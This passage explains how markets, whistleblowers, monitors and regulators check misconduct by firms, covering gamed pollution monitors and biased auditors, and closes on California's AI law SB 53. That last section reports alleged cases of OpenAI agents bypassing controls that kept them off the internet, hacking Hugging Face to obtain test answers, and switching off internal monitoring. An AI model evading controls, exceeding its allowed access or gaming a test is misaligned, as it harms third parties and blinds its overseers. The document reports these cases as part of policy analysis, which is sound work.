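After Volkswagen confessed, German prosecutors took nearly three years to fine it, but drivers could stop buying its cars and shareholders could sell their shares the same day. The dependence view relies on this kind of pressure. Customers can stop buying from a company that cheats them, but people who breathe the exhaust from a stranger's car may have no business with its maker to withdraw. If markets protect them anyway, companies that pollute should lose business on top of what courts and regulators make them pay. Economists have looked for that extra loss in share prices.

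### Separating reputation from fines

An *event study* measures how much news changed a company's share price. The researcher estimates the return the shares would have earned without the news, usually from how they move with the rest of the market. The difference between the actual and expected return is the *abnormal return*, and multiplying it by the company's market value gives the loss in dollars.

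A share is a claim on future profits, so this loss includes everything that investors expect the news to cost. Some of the money will go to the government, to victims and to the contractors who clean up. The rest is what investors expect to lose because customers, workers and lenders will offer the company worse terms:

reputational loss = total loss in share value − (expected fines + damages + clean-up costs).

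Suppose the pigment company is worth $2 billion and its shares usually move in step with the market. A newspaper reports the solvent in the river on a day when the market falls 1%, and the company's shares fall 8%. The abnormal return is −7%, a loss of $140 million. Investors expect $10 million in fines, $20 million in damages and the $100 million clean-up that the plant had avoided. These total $130 million, and the remaining $10 million is the reputational loss.

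If the newspaper had instead found lead in the pigment the company sells to toymakers, the abnormal fall might have been 20%, or $400 million. Subtracting expected legal costs of $50 million would leave a reputational loss of $350 million.

The reputational loss is calculated by subtraction, so any error in the other numbers carries over into it. If investors expected legal costs $20 million lower than the researcher assumes, the true reputational loss in the river case is $30 million, three times the estimate. In the toy case, the same error changes the result by only 6%. The estimate may also miss part of the fall if rumours spread before the newspaper came out.

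The formula also counts the $100 million clean-up as a penalty, although an honest owner would have paid it from the start. If the chance of detection is one half, an owner that pollutes keeps $100 million if undetected and loses $40 million overall if caught, so polluting still leaves it $30 million ahead on average.

### What investors expect pollution to cost

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to American companies that broke environmental law. The companies lost a significant amount of market value, but the loss was about equal to their legal penalties. The researchers concluded that the law punishes such violations and that lost reputation adds little.

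Mirova, an asset manager, gives more of the study's figures in a summary with the same title. The study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58% when the first report was of formal charges. Where the researchers knew the penalties, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, while the cost of cleaning up or complying averaged $93.6 million. Most of the legal costs were therefore for cleanup or compliance, part of which an honest company might have paid for anyway.

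Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, well above the average share loss of 0.62%, so none of the loss is left to attribute to reputation. But the gap also suggests that investors had already expected some of the bad news, in which case the method missed part of the damage. When Karpoff and his colleagues left out cases that first reached the press at settlement, about a fifth of the share loss remained after legal penalties. They could not distinguish this remainder from zero, but that does not show it was zero. Even if it was real, a fifth of a 1.69% fall would cost the pigment company about $7 million, far too little to change a decision worth $100 million.

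In an earlier version of the study, Lott and colleagues gave the expected reason, that a polluter's customers still get the same product. They also mentioned exceptions that other economists had suggested. A company with a bad record may struggle to find a town that will accept its next incinerator. Customers may also distrust a company that falsifies its pollution data, as prosecutors accused the chemical company FMC of doing in 1980. Such effects could be large for a few companies without showing up in an average over hundreds.

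Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They then tested more recent data, in case investors' growing stated concern for the environment had made a difference. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational loss was still insignificant on average. The average legal penalty had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying it. This gives shareholders less reason to ask whether a company is polluting, but it does not prove that deterrence has weakened, since deterrence depends on how the penalty compares with the gain from polluting.

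### What they expect fraud to cost

Misleading investors costs companies far more than harming outsiders does. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 companies that American authorities began enforcement action against between 1978 and 2002 for misreporting their accounts. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value over the days when news of the misconduct came out.

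Part of this loss corrects an inflated share price rather than punishing the company. Suppose a company has assets of $100 and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets. If its managers overstate the assets by $10, its market value rises from $150 to $165, then falls back to $150 when the truth comes out. Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated this correction from the assets that companies later wrote off, and subtracted it and the legal penalties from the total loss.

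| Part of the loss | Share of total | Average per company |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the inflated value | 24.5% | $97 million |
| Expected fines and settlements | 8.8% | $35 million |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $265 million |

The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Some of the measured loss may not be reputational, because companies often falsify their accounts to hide a failing business, and the news may have revealed more trouble than the write-offs captured. But the reputational loss per dollar of inflated value was even larger among companies that survived the enforcement process, so business failure probably doesn't explain most of it.

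Comparing these two American studies probably exaggerates how much better markets protect trading partners in general, because fraud and pollution differ in more than who gets hurt. When a company's accounts turn out to be false, the shareholders who were harmed also set its share price, using figures they have just learned not to trust.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) made a fairer comparison, using cases in which British authorities had penalised companies for breaking financial rules. From 2001 to early 2011, the authorities announced each case only once, after they had finished investigating and set the penalty. Private lawsuits by investors were also very rare in Britain. The researchers therefore did not have to guess what penalty investors expected, or add up share price movements over several years of leaks and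 hearings.

Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines, but only misconduct that hurt customers or investors caused such losses. When a company had wronged people it did not trade with, for example by failing to control money laundering, the announcement of the fine had no effect on its share price. The same authorities handled both kinds of case under the same procedure, so differences between environmental and financial enforcement cannot explain the gap. In a VoxEU column, the three researchers concluded that fines should be much larger for wrongs against outsiders, because the company suffers no reputational loss on top of the fine.

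### Evidence that investors mind pollution

Later studies partly contradict this. Hansen and Marcet (2024), in *The Impact of Corporate Environmental Violations on the Cost of Financing*, looked at American companies that raised money between 2000 and 2019, within a year of an environmental fine. These companies paid about 0.11 percentage points more interest on new bonds than similar companies did, an increase of 5%. They also had to sell new shares at a discount about 2.1 percentage points larger, an increase of almost 50%.

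The extra financing costs are small in dollar terms. If the pigment company borrowed $500 million, it would pay about $540,000 a year in extra interest. A $200 million share sale would cost it an extra $4.2 million. Both amounts are far below the $100 million it saves by polluting, and an event study could easily miss them in a company worth $2 billion. The fined companies were also more likely than the average unpenalised company to issue debt or shares, so the higher costs did not stop them from raising money.

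Hansen and Marcet checked whether the fined companies were simply in financial difficulty and found no consistent sign of it. But a lender can charge a polluter more without caring about the harm, because the company may face another fine or an expensive order to install new equipment. The extra cost was larger after large fines and in polluting industries, but both the harm and the legal risk are greater in those cases, so the difference does not show which one concerned investors.

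Chinese evidence raises a similar doubt about whether falls in share prices measure lost reputation. Hossain, Wang and Yu (2024), in *The reputational costs of corporate environmental underperformance*, found surprisingly strong falls after news of environmental violations, although Chinese fines were small, and interpreted them as a considerable loss of reputation. Xia, Hua and Zhang (2024), in *Environmental violations and share prices in China*, examined 3,602 penalties from 2015 to 2020 and found falls that were statistically significant but generally small. Investors reacted more when the fine was large, when the government banned the company from operating, or when a high-level authority imposed the penalty. They may have been estimating what the government would do next. If investors take a small fine as a warning of a possible shutdown, subtracting only the fine from the company's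 loss in market value counts their fear of a shutdown as lost reputation.

An experiment gives better evidence that investors themselves can change a company's behaviour. In *Do firms respond to calls for environmental improvements made by retail investors?*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2024) used Chinese investor platforms to ask companies that had broken pollution limits to improve. The requests reduced later violations by only 4.2%, and worked best when the researchers also publicised them on social media. The effect may be partly due to regulators, who can read the same posts.

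Investors do seem to mind pollution a little, though often because the law exposes them to losses. A company can expect to lose many times more in the market than in court if it cheats its customers or shareholders, but little beyond its legal costs if it harms outsiders. It faces those legal costs only if an overseer finds out about the harm.

### Who tells the overseers

Employees often know about a violation before anyone outside does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies became public between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find who first brought it to light, which was sometimes not the person the press later celebrated. In about 30% of cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders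 or individual employees exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short-sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Lawyers for shareholders | 3% |

Employees, journalists and industry regulators, such as those who oversee drug companies or utilities, together exposed more than twice as many frauds as auditors, the SEC and shareholders. Most of them had no money in the company and no duty to check its accounts. Investors' share is higher if it includes short-sellers, who profit from bad news that costs ordinary shareholders money. Journalists played a bigger role in the largest cases, and weighting each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed raises the media's share to 24%.

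Access to inside information raised the chance that a given group would expose a fraud by 15 percentage points, although this effect disappeared when the researchers weighted the cases by size. Financial incentives raised that chance by 23 points. Both estimates are crude. The first, for instance, depends heavily on how employees and auditors behaved, because only those two groups counted as having inside access.

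A comparison between industries is more convincing. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. Dyck and his colleagues found that the share of frivolous lawsuits was lower in healthcare, which suggests that the rewards did not simply encourage baseless accusations. The difference in how often employees exposed fraud remained after they allowed for heavier regulation and for flatter hierarchies, in which more employees can see what executives are doing.

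Three employees in the sample whose cases had settled received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but most whistleblowers got far less. Employees hid their identity in ten of the 27 cases they exposed. Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 said that they had been forced out or had seen their jobs change significantly because they spoke up. Many told reporters that they would not speak up again.

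Auditors had reason to stay quiet too. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. Only journalists clearly benefited from exposing fraud. Their career prospects were better than those of colleagues in similar jobs.

These figures cover people who chose to speak, so they probably understate what those who kept silent would have suffered if they had spoken. They also exclude frauds that were never discovered.

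The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, gave whistleblowers new legal protections. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that these had any effect, though their data end only two years later, which may have been too soon to detect one. Still, the right to sue for her job does little for a dismissed employee if nobody in her industry will hire her again.

### Coal miners with a union

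A union can protect an employee in ways that a statute cannot, because her colleagues are there when the manager calls her in. In American coal mines, for example, the main union's contract gives miners their own safety committee, whose members accompany federal inspectors, inspect the mine themselves and can shut dangerous sections. An inspector who visits occasionally may miss a problem that the committee sees every day.

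*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union underground mines from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for factors such as size, age, productivity and mining method. Unionised mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. But they reported over 25% more injuries of other kinds, many of which develop gradually and are hard to trace to work.

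The most likely explanation is that union miners got hurt less but reported more of their injuries. Miners who fear for their jobs may not report a bad back, but a mine can't easily hide a death. The raw counts fit this explanation, since union mines reported 391 injuries for every death and non-union mines reported 175.

An overseer who took injury reports at face value could therefore mistake a safer mine for a more dangerous one. Suppose a union mine has 80 injuries in a year and its miners report 72, while a non-union mine of the same size has 100 and its miners report 50. The union mine is safer but reports 44% more injuries, so an inspectorate that sent its staff wherever reported injuries were highest would send them there.

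Morantz could not show that unions caused the difference in deaths. She had no data on miners' pay or on who they were, and too few mines gained or lost a union for her to reliably compare the same mines before and after. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make unions look less effective than they are. But if the owners who neglect safety are also the best at defeating unions, unions would look more effective than they are. Studies of the 1970s had found no safety benefit, and some found more injuries at union mines, though Morantz points to poor reporting and bitter strikes in those years.

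The miners were protecting themselves, so Morantz's figures don't show that a union would act as firmly over waste in a creek its members never drink from. The fraud cases have a similar limit, since most of the victims were investors or the government, who had lawyers.

But employees can know about a harm regardless of who suffers it. DuPont's staff knew about the PFOA in local tap water years before regulators did, and the operators at the pigment plant would know about the solvent long before the town did. A union might stop the owner from firing an operator who spoke up, and a share of the fine would give her a reason to speak. American law offers that share mainly to people who expose fraud against the government, so she would usually get no reward for reporting a poisoned river.

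## Whether better monitoring corrects firms that resist it

If nobody inside a plant speaks up, overseers can still try to monitor it themselves. On the ignorance view, weak signals protect a polluter, so a stronger signal should make it pollute less, even if it doesn't want to be monitored. On the dominance view, power protects it, so it should find a way to spoil the new signal or keep polluting while being watched.

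### Monitors with a published calendar

American air monitoring provides a good test. The Clean Air Act limits fine particles in the air. If a county exceeds the limit, factories that want to expand there must install the cleanest equipment at any price, and the federal government can withhold money for roads. But running a monitor every day costs about twice as much as running it every sixth day, so the EPA let many sites monitor only every sixth day and published the dates in advance.

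In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied air quality around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, using satellite measurements of how much sunlight particles blocked. Where monitors ran only one day in six, pollution was 1.6% higher on the unmonitored days. Few natural or business cycles repeat every six days, and Zou found no such gap around monitors that ran daily. At 490 sites where monitoring ended, the gap disappeared afterwards, although the official monitoring calendar continued.

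The gap in pollution between unmonitored and monitored days grew to more than 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when they had been far below it. A 7% gap can decide whether a county passes. Suppose the limit is 15 micrograms per cubic metre and a county's air contains 16 on unmonitored days. If that is 7% more than on monitored days, the monitor records just under 15, and the county passes even though its true average is about 15.8.

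When monitors that ran one day in six closed, pollution rose on the days they would have run and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days rather than moving their dirtiest work to other days. The monitors therefore reduced pollution, but only on the days they ran.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) makes the size of the problem less certain. The office's analysts studied 2014 to 2020 and found about 9% more fine-particle pollution on days when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off. Zou had found almost no gap at such sites. Their result for the one-day-in-six schedule, where Zou had found a gap, was inconclusive. The EPA replied that its own analyses, which it did not share, did not support the findings. It did stop publishing the monitoring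 calendar in December 2024.

### Gaming by local governments

State and local governments, like factories, may have a reason to evade air pollution monitoring. The EPA judges whole counties against federal air standards, and these governments both run the monitors and share the penalties when a county fails. An association of local governments in Texas estimated that failing the standards could cost the San Antonio area as much as $36 billion.

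Many local governments issue warnings on high-pollution days and ask people to drive less. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue these warnings on days when monitors were running. The difference amounted to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, probably far too few to explain the whole gap, but it suggests that some officials timed warnings to the monitoring schedule. Gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products, which often have spare capacity and can more easily pause for a day. Zou suspects that officials helped coordinate such pauses, because they know last month's readings and factories usually don't, but he could not observe this directly.

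A daily monitor can also miss the worst days if somebody switches it off. In September 2013 a monitor on the roof of a Jersey City fire station recorded nothing for 13 days, during which officials deliberately caused a huge traffic jam by closing lanes to the George Washington Bridge. The EPA blamed faulty equipment, and the monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, therefore looked at its longer record. Jersey City issued 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014, and on those days the monitor was 33% less likely than usual to produce a reading.

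The researchers then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors across the country. Even if every monitor were run honestly, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 68, so they used methods that account for this. The suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. The test didn't use location, so the clusters are unlikely to be due to chance. Within a given state, monitors were 64% more likely to look suspicious in counties that had already failed a federal standard.

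EPA staff suggested that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to get them ready for the coming pollution. Mu and colleagues replied that such maintenance would still have made the monitors miss the peaks they were meant to record. The EPA is poorly placed to tell whether the innocent explanation is right. It lets a monitor miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings, and its auditors check very few of the rest. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, they picked about 20 data points for detailed review. The Inspector General's office estimated that the agency submits about 446,000 data points for fine particles alone over the three years such an audit covers.

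The ignorance view explains why the EPA missed all this, but not why local officials would want that. These officials oversee the factories, but their areas lose jobs and road money if the EPA finds out, so the factories don't have to lobby them. This is close to the pressure Lindblom described. It means that adding an overseer does not strengthen a signal if the new overseer also benefits from a low reading.

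### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

The best evidence that honest monitoring changes behaviour comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly environmental audits. Auditors visited each plant three times a year to measure its pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, as Enron had with Arthur Andersen. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently did not take them all.

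Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to try a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks of the original reading.

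In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers re-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors that they might. The table gives the share of readings for boiler dust that were just under the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

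| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Re-checks just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, at random | 39% | 14% |

Where plants chose their auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

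About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new arrangement polluted 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The fall can be larger than the limit of 30 milligrams per litre only because many plants were several times over it.

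The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. This may be because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. In the regulator's own files, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where it found a plant up to 1.5 times over a limit, compared with more than 70% where a plant was more than ten times over. In terms of the deterrence condition, the experiment raised p for all plants, but F was large only for the worst polluters.

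A companion experiment by the same four economists supports this reading. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes how they doubled the rate of inspections at some Gujarat plants, choosing the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more often. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, which were the plants the regulator was prepared to punish, than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

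The audit experiment supports the ignorance view in one important way. The regulator was willing to punish severe pollution, and plants responded once it was likely to hear about it. But the auditors could already measure the pollution with existing instruments, and had kept quiet because they depended on the plants for their fees. In Emerson's terms, this dependence gave each plant power over its auditor, and the reform removed that power by having someone else pay the auditor. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part mattered, but reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered.

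### Inspections, fines and publicity

Visits by government inspectors also help. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety agency had chosen at random to inspect with 409 similar ones it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

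Publicising one employer's violations can improve compliance at neighbouring workplaces. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of around $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared the areas around workplaces just above and just below the cutoff, which had committed similar violations. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

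Employers seem to have complied mainly because they feared how their own workers would react. This is good evidence for the dependence view, but the workers were also the people at risk. A press release about a solvent in the river would put less pressure on the pigment company if its staff lived upstream and were not exposed.

Fines also influence other firms nearby. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied water pollution from 217 large American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds, and other mills improved almost as much as the fined one. Mills seem to have taken the fine as a sign of how strict the regulator was. The effect fell to about 27% in the second year.

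The mills reported their own discharges, so fines might have led them to lie. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs of this by comparing months with an inspector present to months without one, and found no difference. A bigger weakness is that the sample contains only 24 fines. Regulators may also have imposed these fines while becoming stricter in other ways that the data do not record.

The fines averaged $48,000, but spread over all 423 violations the mills committed, they came to only about $2,700 per violation. Either the mills feared something worse than the fine, such as bad publicity or harsher treatment next time, or obeying the limits cost them very little. Neither explanation implies that a $48,000 fine would deter a company that saves $100 million by polluting.

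### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators rarely begin with a fine. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and become harsher only if the firm does not cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid, with advice and persuasion at the wide base, where most cases end. Above that come warning letters, civil fines and criminal prosecution, and at the top the regulator suspends or revokes the firm's licence. Persuasion takes few resources and does not antagonise firms that would have complied anyway. But it works on other firms only if they believe the regulator will move on to harsher measures.

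Suppose the pigment company receives a warning letter. If it ignores the letter it will pay a fine of $15 million, and if it still refuses to clean up it will pay another $40 million. After that, the state may revoke its licence, which would cost it $600 million. If x is the chance that the state would really do so, holding out to the end costs the owner, in millions of dollars,

15 + 40 + 600x.

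Cleaning up costs $100 million, so if x is above 7.5%, the owner does best to comply as soon as the letter arrives. If the county needs the jobs so badly that x is close to zero, the owner will pay both fines and keep polluting.

The lower steps matter too, because a regulator whose only sanction is closing the plant faces the same difficulty that Holder described with the largest banks.

Ayres and Braithwaite saw a danger in their own proposal, because a regulator that cooperates with a firm for years may end up serving it. To guard against this, they suggested giving a third party, such as an environmental group or a union, a formal seat in the process. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to prosecute. The firm would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. If it did, rival groups could compete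 for the seat.

The evidence tests only parts of this design. Shimshack and Ward found no detectable effect from formal notices and orders without fines, which form the middle of the pyramid. But Ayres and Braithwaite would not expect a warning to work unless something worse might follow. Of the 23 authorities in the study, 18 issued such notices and only eight ever imposed a fine, so many of the warnings came from regulators that mills had never seen impose one. A better test would be whether notices worked in the eight jurisdictions that did impose fines.

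The Gujarat regulator often used the harsh measures at the top of the enforcement pyramid, and plants took them seriously. However, it reserved the harshest for the largest violations, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite would reserve them for firms that refuse to cooperate.

None of these studies tests giving a third party a seat in the negotiations. The closest practical example is the miners' own safety committee in unionised coal mines. Press releases inform outsiders but give them no seat in the negotiations and no right to prosecute.

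### Firms stronger than their regulator

Most of the firms in the Gujarat experiment were weaker than the agency overseeing them. Each plant had less than about $2 million invested in it, and the regulator had cut off utilities to nearly a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. Their industry had asked the High Court to abolish the audits, and lost. A company with more influence might have won, or kept the right to choose its auditor, as Boeing chose its own compliance consultant.

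The American paper mills are a somewhat harder case, because a large mill can matter a great deal to a small town. Shimshack and Ward found that larger mills broke their limits less often than smaller ones, contrary to what the dominance view would predict. But cleaning waste water may be cheaper per tonne of paper at a large mill, and an influential mill may have obtained a looser limit.

Better monitoring raises only the chance of detection. Even certain detection would not deter the pigment company if its influence kept the penalty below the $100 million it saves. In addition to road tests, Volkswagen's American regulators had the power to keep its new cars off the market.

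A plant in Port Arthur, Texas, illustrates how a determined company can use monitoring data to avoid detection. The Inspector General's report describes an unnamed company that in 2017 obtained a nearby air monitor's readings from the Texas regulator every five minutes. The company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less. The description closely matches an account by Grist, an environmental news site, of a plant owned by Oxbow. According to Grist, employees shut down the kilns when the wind blew towards the monitor and left them running otherwise.

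Here, faster and more detailed readings helped the polluter, because it could act on them and the regulator had only one fixed monitor nearby to rely on. Texas was not necessarily favouring the company, since it treats the readings as public information that anyone with a suitable server can request. Oklahoma had given another of the company's plants similar access, but withdrew it after someone alleged that a company was changing its operations to keep its readings down. The company could therefore exploit a monitor for longer in Texas than in Oklahoma, so its power cannot be the whole explanation.

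Strott (2026), in *A prodigious Port Arthur polluter will voluntarily install pollution controls*, reported for Public Health Watch that Oxbow, owned by the billionaire William Koch, had agreed to install pollution controls at a plant that emits 80% of its county's sulphur dioxide. Residents had pressed the company for decades, and it had faced a federal civil rights complaint and a lawsuit accusing it of gaming clean air laws. Residents could request the data and go to court, which gave them some of the powers Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for third parties. They apparently had much less say over the terms of the permit, which still lets each smokestack emit nearly half a ton of sulphur dioxide an hour. Colin Cox, one of the lawyers who filed the civil rights complaint, said the company could stay within those limits without changing how it pollutes.

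## How far governments have corrected AI developers

Oxbow could meet its permit without polluting less because the limits were loose. In July 2026, a breach exposed a similar weakness in California's law on advanced AI. Models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Lawmakers had listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among their concerns, but the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state. Courts have not yet ruled on the breach, so much of what is known about OpenAI's conduct comes from allegations, its own statements, or both.

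### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the AI law SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The full text is in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

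A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits *catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

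Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state keeps these reports confidential too. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

The law makes a large developer follow its own framework but lets the developer decide most of what the framework contains. A developer that runs nine of the ten safety tests it promised therefore breaks the law, even if a competitor complies by promising and running only three. DuPont had similar freedom when it raised its own safety guideline for PFOA. But a developer that changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't relax its standards as quietly as DuPont did.

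SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. But she gets no share of any fine, and Dyck and colleagues' study of whistleblowers found more evidence that rewards worked than that legal protection did.

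### Why the law missed the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. California alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face said the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

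SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion.

The remaining kind, which comes closer, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. But bypassing a control does not always involve deception, and the law excludes behaviour during tests designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether a test of hacking skill counts as such a test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

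The law requires reports mostly after the worst harms have occurred, so the state may never learn about near misses, which are far more common.

Industry opposition helped to shape the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and took risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The committee did not specify which categories, so the Hugging Face breach might not have been reportable under an earlier draft either. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the mistake was Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, Wiener's broader bill.

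SB 53 comes closer to meeting Moss and Carpenter's standard for proving capture than most alleged cases do. Trade groups opposed the bill, lawmakers changed it in their favour, and a legislative committee recorded the reason. It is harder to show that the public interest required the stronger version. The governor had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and a weak law may have been the most California could pass. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill. If this was capture, it was probably the weak kind, because the public still learns more with SB 53 than without it.

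### From the breach to a lawsuit

According to the state, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, told it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face had advantages that the town below the pigment plant lacks: security staff, records of who had entered its systems, and a single culprit that soon confirmed its role.

A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed to define serious incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

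That definition would include the Hugging Face breach. It would not include an agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring, because no other organisation's security is involved. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to do this. OpenAI had also asked for stronger protection against models that get round internal controls, but a duty to prevent such incidents would not require companies to report them.

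In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI was breaking the existing law, SB 53. Forlini (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, and promised in it to assign every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

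OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project answered that the older policy contains no assessment of loss of control. The missing tiers are easy to confirm, so the two sides disagree about what the law and OpenAI's promise require. Neither a court nor the attorney general had settled this when the allegation appeared.

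Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. That could be enough to make a company publish a few numbers, which costs almost nothing, but not to make it assign a tier honestly if doing so would commit it to safeguards that delayed a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. He sued the company on 16 November under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are much broader than SB 53.

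| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
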